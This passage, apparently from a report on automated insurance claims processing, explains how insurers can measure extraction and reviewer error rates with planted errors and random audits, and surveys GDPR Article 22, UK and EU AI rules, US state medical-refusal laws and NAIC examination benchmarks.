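The insurer's ordinary records show only the override rate, which is the same for both teams. To compare how well the teams catch errors, the insurer can change values it knows are correct, mix them into the queue, and count how many of these planted errors each team misses.

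If reviewers corrected h real errors and their miss rate is m, we can also estimate that the software made about h / (1 − m) errors in total. That is 4 / 0.8 = 5 for Team A and 4 / 0.2 = 20 for Team B.

With false corrections, the override rate is

e(1 − m) + (1 − e)s

where e is the share of values that are wrong and s is the share of correct values that reviewers spoil. In the first example, 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.005 gives about 1.9%, or 19 changes in 1,000 values. A second person can check all 19 against the documents and find the five that were false corrections. Finding the six missed errors by rereading is slower, because they are hidden among 981 approvals, and the second person would have to reread about 160 of them to find one.

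Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If Team B were tested on obvious typing mistakes and caught 60 out of 100, the insurer would estimate seven original errors instead of 20. A useful set includes subtotals in place of totals, invoice dates in place of dates of service, and lines missing from a long bill. The insurer should also keep results separate by type of error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in scientific papers, and the checker found 67% of those in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references.

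Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate. If a reviewer misses six of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 12% to 54%. If the reviewer misses 30 of 100, the interval is 21% to 40%. An insurer that plants 20 errors a week across a team can therefore measure the team's miss rate in five weeks, but it would need much longer to judge each member fairly.

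Planting errors makes them more common, which may make reviewers more alert, so the measured miss rate may be slightly too low. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where. The system must restore the correct value before it pays or refuses anything, or the test will cause wrong decisions.

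## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Because reviewers' time is limited, insurers commonly let software approve claims but allow only a person to refuse them. Suncorp plans a "human gate" for rejected claims, and Allianz sends potential food-spoilage rejections to experienced claims handlers. Some laws require a similar rule, while others also restrict automatic decisions that favour the customer.

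### The argument for the asymmetric rule

The argument has five premises:

1. A wrong refusal usually hurts the customer more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer.
2. The insurer chose the software and the threshold, so it should bear the cost of their mistakes.
3. An insurer can find wrong payments by checking its own files, but it rarely hears about a wrong refusal unless the customer objects.
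4. A person who looks at a proposed refusal will catch a useful share of the wrong ones.
5. Refusals are rare enough for people to look at all of them.

Wrongly refusing a 2,000-dollar claim can determine whether one person continues a treatment, while wrongly paying it costs each customer a fraction of a cent when spread over a million policies. The premise about harm is still the easiest to attack, because insurers recover overpayments from other customers through premiums. Wrong refusals can also stay hidden if few people appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

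Refusals also tend to contain more extraction errors than payments do. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 970 are valid and 30 are for treatment the policy doesn't cover. The software spots all 30, but on 1% of the valid claims it misreads a date or a diagnosis in a way that makes the claim look uncovered. It then proposes about 40 refusals, and about ten of them, or a quarter, are wrong.

If each review costs 10 dollars, checking all 40 costs 400 dollars. If the average claim is worth 400 dollars and reviewers catch seven of the ten errors, customers receive 2,800 dollars that they would otherwise have lost.

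This benefit depends on the review being substantive. The rule doesn't justify paying all other claims unchecked, so approvals still need a threshold and a cap.

### Approvals that hurt the customer

When the software reads a $784 invoice as $184, the insurer underpays the claim without denying it. Under the asymmetric rule, no person reviews the payment, and the customer may assume that the deductible explains the difference.

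Sending every payment below the claimed amount to a person catches a misread invoice only if the claimed amount comes from a second source. If the claim form asks the customer to type the total, the software can compare the typed 784 with the 184 it read from the invoice and stop the payment. Otherwise, the insurer can ask the customer to confirm the extracted values before it pays.

Underwriting has a similar gap. If the software records the father's heart disease as the applicant's own and the insurer charges him too much, the insurer still counts the application as accepted in its statistics. He may never learn that he qualified for the standard price, so he has less reason to complain than someone who receives a refusal letter.

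Delay is harder to fix. Software can approve easily read claims at once, while customers with handwritten invoices may wait for a reviewer even when the software has read them correctly. An insurer can shorten the wait by asking for a better photo at upload, or by paying the part of a claim that isn't in doubt. It should also monitor automatic requests for more information, because if the customer gives up and the software closes the claim, the claim has been refused without human review.

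The asymmetric rule therefore works only if the insurer defines an adverse decision by its effect on the customer. Reduced payments, higher premiums, new exclusions and claims closed for lack of a reply all count as adverse. Ordinary deductibles do not, because counting them would send nearly every claim to a reviewer.

### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if the customer never invokes it.

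Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let customers obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In some cases, therefore, the insurer can refuse automatically and involve a person only afterwards.

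For health data, the contract exception isn't enough, and the insurer needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Anna Lindqvist's outpatient claim contains the diagnosis code for acute bronchitis, so this stricter rule applies if the decision on her claim falls under Article 22. The rule doesn't cover a dog's diagnosis in a pet insurance claim, because that isn't health data about the owner.

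It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the decision to pay her 107.20 dollars. A small payment may not affect her significantly, but it settles what she is owed under a contract, which is arguably a legal effect. Nothing in the article limits it to unfavorable decisions.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a special provision for insurance, comes close to the asymmetric rule. It allows a fully automated decision on an insurance benefit if the insurer grants the customer's request. It also allows automated decisions that apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the insurer doesn't grant the request in full, the customer must be able to get a person to intervene. Both kinds of decision may use health data. The provision would be largely unnecessary if granting a claim could never fall under Article 22. Anna's claim raises the same problem of definition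 as before. She submitted a bill for 184 dollars and the policy entitles her to 107.20, so whether the insurer has granted her request depends on what she asked for.

Regulators enforce Article 22. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

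The authority objected to temporary deactivations as well as permanent ones. Insurers should therefore be wary of treating a "provisional" automatic refusal as harmless because someone might reverse it later. A driver loses income while the account is deactivated, and a patient may postpone treatment while a claim is on hold.

### SCHUFA and scores that settle the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A woman the court calls OQ was refused a loan after a lender received negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighed the factors, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

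The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the decision because it hadn't made one, and neither would the lender, because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

Unlike a credit score, which rates a person, a confidence score rates only how well a document was read. It may determine whether a person reviews Anna's claim, but not whether she is a good customer or the claim is valid.

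The judgment matters more for the life insurance application. Suppose a vendor's software reads the 52-year-old applicant's medical records and returns a risk grade from A to E, and the insurer declines nearly everyone with an E. The grade plays the same part as SCHUFA's score, so it would probably count as a decision itself, even if an underwriter signs every letter.

Much depends on how the insurer uses the grade. The CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An insurer's override records could serve as similar evidence. If underwriters change only 0.4% of the grades, a court might conclude that the grade settles the decision. The insurer could reply that the grades are nearly always right, but it would need planted errors or independent readings to support that.

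The CJEU's judgment also requires any national law that authorises automatic decisions to oblige companies to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. The judges didn't set a maximum error rate, but an insurer that has never checked its confidence scores against the facts would struggle to show that it meets this standard.

### The UK rules since February 2026

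The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, companies may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell customers about the decision, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request.

Health data is again an exception. A decision that relies on it, even in part, can be automatic only with explicit consent, or if the decision meets a condition of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Certain insurance purposes can meet the public interest condition.

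Anna's insurer could therefore ask for her explicit consent when she uploads the invoice. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, advises companies in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) to present this consent separately from any other and explain how the automated decision-making (ADM) works. Consent must also be freely given, so the insurer would probably have to offer a human reviewer to anyone who declines. If the insurer relies on the contract instead, the ICO asks whether there is a reasonable, less intrusive way to fulfil it. If staff could pay the claim by hand a few days later, the insurer would have to explain why that isn't good enough.

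The Act can require the same safeguards for an insurer's automatic payment as for an automatic refusal. Parliament limited "significant decisions" to those with an adverse effect in the provisions for the police, but not in the general provisions that apply to insurers. Charging a higher premium can also count as a significant decision. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes an insurer that infers driving behaviour from social media posts and bases the premium on the resulting score. The regulator considers this automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement.

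An insurer might avoid these restrictions by arguing that people made the decision when they wrote the policy. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human isn't making its own decision. The ICO's example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The argument seems to fit software that subtracts a 50-dollar deductible and pays 80% of the rest, but not software that works out from a doctor's letter whether a condition existed before the policy began, because that software has to evaluate information about the patient.

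#### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The test in UK law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects that person to review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. This applies to each decision separately. The following table applies the draft guidance to roles in a claims department.

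| What the person does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Designs the software or sets the threshold | No, because this happens long before any particular claim |
| Types in a missing date, after which the software decides | No, because the person only supplies data |
| Checks a random sample of decisions | Not for the claims outside the sample |
| Approves refusals in batches without opening the files | No, because the person hasn't considered the relevant data |
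| Reads the invoice and can change the result before the customer hears of it | Yes, with suitable training |
| Reconsiders a refusal after the customer complains | No, because the decision has already taken effect |

Reviewing an automatic refusal on appeal, as in the last row, doesn't make it a human decision, even though insurers must offer such a review as a safeguard. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this review human intervention and distinguishes it from human involvement, which comes before the decision.

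The row about missing dates is the most relevant to confidence gates. A clerk who corrects one doubtful field can prevent a wrong payment, but under the draft guidance the decision would still count as solely automated. An insurer that wants a human decision has to give the clerk the whole claim to review.

These criteria are still in draft form, which the regulator published on 31 March 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected before 2027. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

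### Whether extraction is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their use and places the heaviest duties short of a ban on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists many of these uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. According to Lehtmets (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 discuss what counts as risk assessment and pricing, and how to treat related products such as long-term care and credit life insurance.

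Deciding whether to reimburse Anna's bronchitis bill is neither risk assessment nor pricing, so software that only handles her claim is probably not high-risk. That could change if the insurer also uses the extracted diagnosis to set her premium at renewal. The life insurance application clearly falls within the high-risk category.

But Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify by performing only a "narrow procedural task". Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, which is almost a definition of extraction.

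#### The case for and against the exemption

An insurer that makes automatic offers could argue that its extraction software qualifies because the recital mentions exactly this task. According to the recital, the risks of such narrow tasks remain limited even in a high-risk area. The insurer could add that the software makes no decisions, since it copies "heart disease, 2014" from a hospital letter into a field and a separate rule sets the price.

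However, Article 6(3) limits the exemption to systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under Recital 53, such a system has no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. If no person reads the 90 pages, the extracted fields are the pricing rule's only information about the applicant. A missed line about heart disease changes the price by 800 dollars a year, which is hard to call immaterial.

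Extraction always affects the outcome in this sense, including when an underwriter relies on the extracted fields. If that were enough to lose the exemption, the recital's example would have little use. On a more workable reading, the exemption depends on how much the software has to interpret. Copying a date of birth from a labelled box is a narrow procedural task, but choosing among eleven mentions of a diagnosis, some recording it as suspected and others as ruled out, requires a judgment about the applicant's health. Without a reviewer, that judgment determines the offer.

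The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their health. Recording a doctor's written diagnosis is probably not profiling, but assigning the applicant to a risk class is. A system that does both is high-risk as a whole. Selling the extraction module separately might keep that module out of the high-risk category, but an insurer that buys a general extraction tool and turns it into an automatic underwriting system can take on a provider's legal duties.

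Modulos, which sells AI governance software, reads the Commission's draft similarly. It says many support tools stay outside the high-risk category if they don't profile people, evaluate individuals or substantively influence decisions. The draft isn't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Until then, an insurer has a reasonable case for the exemption if underwriters read the records themselves and use the extracted fields as an index, but a weak one if the fields trigger an offer with no review. Any provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons.

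#### What human oversight would require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, so a screen that encourages underwriters to click "accept" would be a poor fit. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each insurance decision, so a life insurer could comply with it and still decline some applicants automatically, subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

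The high-risk duties for insurance start on 2 December 2027. In May, Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) described this date as a proposal, but the amending law entered into force on 27 July. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an insurer can't wait until 2027 to decide who may refuse an application.

### State laws on medical refusals in the United States

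Some American states require insurers to have a clinician make decisions to refuse care as medically unnecessary, which is a narrower approach than regulating automated decisions in general. California passed such a law, Senate Bill 1120, in 2024, and other states followed its example.

| State and law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
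| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination, even partly |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not replace the health professional's role in the decision, or deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review medical-necessity refusals and use independent judgment |

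Nebraska's "sole basis" wording allows a reviewing doctor to rely heavily on an automated recommendation, while Arizona requires the doctor to think independently. California's law covers delays and modifications as well as refusals, so an insurer can't avoid it by approving five days of treatment when the patient's doctor asked for ten. Texas has the strictest wording but exempts administrative support, which probably includes data extraction.

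These laws would protect Anna against only some extraction errors. Suppose her policy began on 10 March and the software reads her visit of 12 March as 2 March. The insurer refuses the claim because she wasn't covered yet. The refusal is wrong, but it isn't based on medical necessity, so no clinician has to review it. The same applies if a misread diagnosis code triggers an exclusion in the policy. If the misread code instead leads the software to classify the visit as medically unnecessary, these states require a clinician to make the decision. California's law requires that clinician to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, which gives them a chance to notice that the code is wrong.

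The laws also don't cover every policy. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and Anna's international policy may be exempt if an insurer issued it abroad. General insurance law still applies, and the association of state insurance regulators maintains that it applies whether people or algorithms decide (Mondaq, 2026). An insurer that wrongly refuses Anna's claim because of a misread date therefore can't blame the software, even where no statute required a person to review the claim.

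#### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

The best-known American lawsuit about insurers using algorithms to refuse coverage concerns nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer. It estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end payments against doctors' advice, and that patients won more than 90% of appeals. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

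In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. In its policy documents, the insurer had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the ruling depended partly on what the insurer had promised its customers. The court didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

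The dispute is about prediction rather than data extraction. Software could read every page of a patient's hospital record correctly and still underestimate how long she needs to recover.

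## What error rates and controls supervisors expect

The laws on refusals determine who has to decide, but they don't set a maximum error rate. The closest thing to one in American insurance supervision comes from market conduct examinations, in which a state insurance department checks how a company treats its customers. Examiners review a sample of files and compare the share that break a rule with a benchmark of 7% for claims and 10% for other practices.

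The 7% benchmark isn't permission for an insurer to get up to 7% of its automatic claims decisions wrong, and it measures something different from an extraction test.

### Where the 7% comes from

Both benchmarks appear in the *Market Regulation Handbook* (2017), a manual for examiners from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of the states' chief insurance regulators. The NAIC also writes model laws, which take effect only where a state enacts them. Under its model law on unfair claims practices, an insurer can break the law by committing a prohibited act often enough to indicate a "general business practice". Under the handbook, examiners presume such a practice if more than 7% of claims are in error. A state's courts may apply a different standard, and later editions of the handbook may differ.

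Examiners also use the 7% in a statistical test, which a company usually passes on the first sample only if its own error rate is well below 7%. They first draw a small sample to see whether they can rule out an error rate of 7%. In one of the NAIC's examples, they check 76 of 200 claims. If they find two errors or fewer, they can stop, because a company with a 7% error rate would do that well only 4.8% of the time. If they find three, they draw a larger sample, even though three in 76 is less than 4%. By the same arithmetic, a company with a true error rate of 5% would face the larger sample about four times in five.

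The NAIC calls this second use the "tolerance level" and warns that it has "little to do with the real tolerance" a state may have for error.

### Why 7% of files is not 7% of fields

An examiner passes or fails each file on a particular test, such as whether the insurer met a deadline. Suppose a state gives insurers 15 days to answer a claim. If Anna Lindqvist's insurer pays her the right amount on day 20, her file fails even though the software read every field correctly. Her file would pass if the insurer paid her on time, even if the software had misspelled the clinic's name.

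Even if every extraction error made a file fail, the failure rate per file would be much higher than the error rate per field, because a file has many fields. The table shows how low the error rate per field must be to keep the failure rate per file below 7%, assuming errors are independent.

| What can go wrong in a file | Error rate per field or step at which 7% of files fail |
|---|---|
| 4 critical fields | 1.8% |
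| 8 fields | 0.9% |
| 100 steps | 0.07% |

If errors cluster in the same claims, somewhat higher error rates per field would be acceptable. But at the 93% accuracy per field that a vendor might offer as "in line with the regulator's 7%", a quarter of outpatient claims would have an error in a critical field.

The result also depends on which files the examiner samples. Suppose an insurer automates 30% of its claims and gets 15% of those wrong, while its clerks get 2% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 5.9%, below the benchmark. The NAIC lets examiners draw a separate sample from a single claims processing centre that concerns them, and they could reasonably do the same for automated claims. They would then find an error rate of about 15%, more than twice the benchmark.

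Wrong refusals can be even harder to see in the overall error rate. If 2% of an insurer's decisions are refusals and all of them are wrong, they add only two percentage points to it.

### Counting claims or counting dollars

Error rates may also appear in contracts with outside claims administrators, which might promise "99% accuracy", and in health insurers' reports of the share of their spending that was paid in error. Readers need to know whether such a figure is a share of claims or of money before comparing it with another.

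Suppose an insurer pays 990 claims of $200 each and ten hospital bills of $20,000 each, for a total of $398,000.

| What went wrong | Share of claims | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| 70 small claims, each off by $5 | 7% | 0.09% |
| One hospital bill overpaid by $10,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The first set of errors would break a promise of 99% accuracy if accuracy is measured by the number of claims, but would easily meet it if accuracy is measured by the amount of money. The second set would do the reverse. If the contract lets overpayments cancel underpayments, and half of the 70 small claims were overpaid and half underpaid, the error in money would be zero.

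A measure based only on payments would also miss wrong refusals, because the insurer pays nothing on them. For an automatic gate, the insurer therefore needs at least a count of wrong decisions and a total of the money involved, separating errors against customers from errors in their favour.

### Why the benchmark is not an allowance

The 7% benchmark is only a test of whether violations are frequent enough to presume a general business practice. Under many other laws, each violation counts regardless of frequency, and the same may be true of unfair claims practices in states that didn't adopt the frequency standard. If examiners find ten violations in 20 files that they didn't choose at random, the NAIC says they can't conclude that half of all files are faulty. But they can still cite the company for ten violations.

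NCOIL's *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025), a template from an organisation of state legislators, looks more lenient. It directs regulators to focus on general business practices rather than "infrequent or unintentional random errors that do not cause consumer harm". That wording fits a clerk's occasional typing mistake in a field that doesn't affect the outcome.

It describes an automatic gate less well. Software that misreads a clinic's invoice template will probably misread every invoice from that clinic, so the errors aren't random. Underpaying a customer by 480 dollars harms them. And although the insurer didn't intend any particular error, it chose a threshold that it expected to let some errors through.

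Clerks make mistakes too, and an insurer that measures its errors shouldn't end up worse off than one that avoids finding out. What it does about the errors matters more. If an insurer learns that its software underpaid 300 customers of one hospital, it can pay them the difference and correct the template. It would struggle to defend leaving them underpaid on the grounds that its overall error rate was below 7%. NCOIL's model law requires regulators to consider self-assessment, self-reporting and repair when they set fines, which gives insurers some encouragement to find and fix errors.

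Supervisors may discover such a pattern late. Under NCOIL's model law, confirmed complaints can trigger a targeted examination, but comprehensive examinations may occur at most once every three years. Complaints are a poor way to detect refusals that customers rarely contest, and an even poorer way to detect underpayments that customers never notice.

### What examiners ask about AI

For AI, the NAIC has mostly relied on asking companies how they control their systems. Its 2023 Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI sets out a governance framework, which roughly half the states have adopted, according to Mondaq. States can word their expectations more sharply. Michigan's insurance and financial services department told companies in a January 2026 bulletin that their decisions should be "not inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases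 AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

Taken literally, "not inaccurate" allows no errors, a standard that neither software nor clerks can meet. Michigan also expects companies to have a written AI program designed to reduce the risk of bad outcomes for consumers, which suggests it will judge a company's controls as well as its individual mistakes.

The NAIC's newer AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of optional questions that examiners can add to their usual reviews. Regulators called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool when they planned the pilot. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), an early draft, lists ten participating states, but twelve had joined by the time the pilot began in March. The states tried the questions on property, life and health insurers until September.

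The supplement has four exhibits. The last column of this table gives possible applications to document reading, not wording from the exhibits.

| Exhibit | What it covers | What it could mean for an automatic gate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number and uses of AI models in each part of the business | The insurer lists the model that reads invoices under claims |
| B | Governance, testing and oversight of vendors | The insurer explains who approved the threshold and how it tested the vendor's confidence score |
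| C | Details of high-risk models | The insurer describes a model whose output can trigger a refusal |
| D | Data used in high-risk models | The insurer lists medical records as a source |

Examiners are likely to start with Exhibit A and go further only if the answers worry them. In the early draft of this exhibit, companies report how many models they use, how many they introduced in the past 12 months, and how many directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact. They don't report how often the models are wrong, so a company with one badly tested extraction model could look safer on this form than a company with ten good ones.

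#### Whether document reading counts as high-risk

Under the early draft, regulators would rely on each company's assessment of which systems are high-risk, though they may ask how the company reached it. States would also spend less time on low-risk back-office systems. An insurer could easily put document reading in that category, because copying numbers from an invoice sounds like clerical work.

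Classing an extraction model as low-risk would be reasonable if it only sorted mail for a clerk, but much less so if the insurer can refuse a claim based on an extracted date without human review. The draft counts a model as having direct consumer impact if, roughly, it augments or automates decisions about consumers. A model that supplies the only facts for a decision arguably does. If the insurer still classes it as low-risk, examiners may never reach Exhibit C, or Exhibit D in its latest form.

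One question proposed for the early draft would help here: how does a company assess a system's autonomy and the reversibility of its actions? An insurer can correct an underpaid bronchitis claim with a second payment, but a life policy issued at the wrong price is much harder to correct.

#### What changed between versions

Mondaq reports that the NAIC published Version 5.0 for comment on 31 August 2026, drawing on the pilot and adding questions about language models and third parties. The pilot evidence was still incomplete. NAIC (2026) materials for a July meeting show that some states had timed their inquiries to fit scheduled examinations and had not yet sent any. A survey of the participating insurers stayed open until 30 September.

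Comments on version 6.0 closed on 30 October, and version 7.0 followed before the NAIC's autumn meeting. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), the new version includes questions about whether a model's validators are independent of its developers, and which changes require new approval or another test. For an outside vendor's model, examiners may ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor the risk and how it learns of important changes. These questions are relevant to confidence gates because a vendor's update can make an old threshold unsafe even if the insurer has changed nothing.

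The working group planned to vote on version 7.0 at the meeting in Dallas on 14–17 November. Legal 500's article is dated 18 November but still describes adoption as a plan, so it doesn't show whether the vote took place or whether version 7.0 was adopted.

### How an insurer can show that its reviewers matter

Version 7.0 also lists three things for regulators to consider about human review. The first is whether reviewers have the authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and examiners look for records showing that they do so. The second is whether reviewers have the experience and qualifications to judge how well the AI tool performs. The third is whether the review process supports effective oversight and the company can show that it works, for example through override and escalation rates.

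To answer the first and third questions, an insurer would have to describe more than its doctors' formal duties. If its doctors have the power to overturn refusals but have never done so, it would have to explain why.

An examiner can't distinguish that case from inattention using override rates alone. In the earlier example of two review teams, both changed 0.4% of values, but Team A left one error behind and Team B left 16. A company would provide better evidence if it also reported how many planted errors its reviewers caught, or how often their decisions matched those of a second person who worked from the original documents.

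Escalation rates are also hard to interpret. Reviewers may escalate many cases because they are careful, or because the screen doesn't show them enough of the document to decide. The rate is informative when the insurer can also show what happened to the escalated cases.

The supplement encourages examiners to ask for documents rather than accept management's description of its controls. But it relies on existing handbooks to guide how much proof they demand, and the working group turned down several commenters' proposals for formal standards of evidence. An insurer therefore can't know in advance whether an examiner will accept a written policy and a monthly override rate, or will also ask to see the test used to justify the confidence threshold.

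### The missing confidence number

None of these questions sets a minimum confidence score. This makes sense, because the same score can mean different error rates in different systems, and vendors could meet any required score by rescaling theirs.

The insurer therefore has to choose a threshold and defend it. A threshold of 0.93 is not equivalent to the 7% benchmark, because the benchmark is a share of all the files in a population, while a calibrated score of 0.93 means that a particular claim has a 7% chance of being wrong. Most claims that pass this threshold would score higher than 0.93, so their average error rate should be below 7%, though it could exceed 7% if the scores are overconfident.

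The benchmark also does not account for how much an error costs. A threshold of 0.93 might suit pharmacy receipts but would be far too low for a hospital claim.

When an examiner asks why a claim passed without review, a good answer would give the loss the insurer considered or the error limit it set, the number of cases it checked, the errors it found, and the date of the last test. The examiner may disagree with the limit but can see how the insurer chose it. Saying only that the vendor recommends a confidence threshold of 0.90 is a poor answer because it leaves out this information.

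### Narrower questions or binding rules

Insurers' trade associations have tried to narrow the supplement from the beginning. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reported heavy criticism before the pilot started. Version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters, including some from the main associations of life, health and property insurers.

One of their arguments is that asking again about a predictable model, such as a fixed pricing formula the insurer has already filed with the state, produces paperwork and little information. Version 7.0 partly accepts this and lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and fixed formulas. For claims, the exclusion could cover a rule that subtracts a $50 deductible and pays 80% of the rest. It shouldn't cover the model that extracts the claim amount, because even a transparent rule will overpay if the model reads $184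 as $784.

The industry also won changes that reduce the burden on companies. The working group removed a question about testing for proxy relationships (data that stands in for a characteristic such as race), dropped a separate question on AI agents, and simplified the question on testing and validation. The last change matters most for automatic gates because it may let a company describe its testing without giving the results.

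Insurers argued unsuccessfully that an adverse impact on consumers should count only if it violates regulatory standards, because an insurer can lawfully raise a premium or decline to renew a policy. They're right that a count of adverse outcomes includes many correct decisions. But under their definition, examiners would have to know that a refusal was wrong before they asked about it. If the software misreads Anna's visit as taking place before her policy began, the refusal will look lawful until someone checks the invoice.

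Someone who wants binding rules can point out that the supplement's exhibits are optional, that states may alter the questions, and that companies have a large say in which models count as high-risk. The companies' answers are also confidential under state examination rules, so customers can't use them to compare insurers' error rates. Insurers might reply that examiners get franker answers when those answers are confidential, and that a rule written in 2026 could soon be out of date.

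A binding rule could require insurers to test automatic refusals separately from payments, using the original documents, and to report how many decisions they checked and how many were wrong. It wouldn't need to set a confidence threshold, so insurers could use whatever software they liked. Supervisors would get error rates, which an inventory of models can't provide.

Some regulators are considering firmer rules. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2025) records a September 2025 discussion of next steps on an AI model law. Another NAIC group is working on oversight of outside vendors and may produce a model law in 2026 or 2027, according to Mondaq. This oversight could cover companies that sell extraction software and confidence scores, because the group's broad definition of a third party includes suppliers of models or their outputs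 for claims and underwriting. California's insurance department is running a survey on AI and has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December 2026 to inform future regulation, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

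## Auditing decisions that no one reviewed

An insurer can't tell a supervisor how often its automatic decisions are wrong unless someone has checked some of them. Reviewers see only the claims that scored below the threshold or failed another check, so their corrections don't show how well the software reads documents it scores at 0.99. If the software misreads an amount but gives it a high score, the insurer pays the claim without review, and the payment record looks like any other.

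Customers report some of these errors, but mostly the ones that cost them money. Someone who was owed $107.20 and received $587.20 has little reason to complain. An insurer that relied on complaints would fix the underpayments customers reported but keep overpaying others.

The insurer therefore needs an audit sample, which it draws at random from the cases that passed without review.

### How an audit works

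Suppose 20,000 claims passed without review last quarter.

1. A computer draws a random sample from all 20,000, including refusals and claims the software closed. Staff can't swap a difficult file for an easier one, and a file that nobody can find stays in the results as unresolved.
2. An auditor reads the original documents and the policy without seeing the extracted values, the scores or the outcome, and works out the correct decision.
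3. If the auditor and the software disagree, a second person reads the file, also blind. A third person settles any case on which the two people differ.
4. The insurer calculates the error rate and its upper confidence limit, as it did when it first tested the threshold.
5. It compares the errors found with the number the scores implied.

If 1,000 sampled claims have an average score of 0.992, the insurer should expect eight errors. Nine could easily occur by chance, but if the scores were accurate, only about 3% of audits would find 14 or more. An insurer that finds that many should suspect that its scores are overconfident.

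Researchers who label data with AI already run similar audits. For *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a person checked 1,000 records without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. In *RSI-Prime* (2026), two people independently reviewed each of 400 random records, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers saw the AI's labels and accepted or rejected them, which is faster but makes automation bias more likely.

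*RSI-Prime* also points out that an audit of existing records can't show how many records the AI left out. An insurer has the same problem if its auditors check only the values the software returned. They could confirm every line it extracted from a hospital bill and never notice that it had skipped the last line. Auditors can avoid this by reading the whole document without seeing the software's output.

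### Large claims and rare documents

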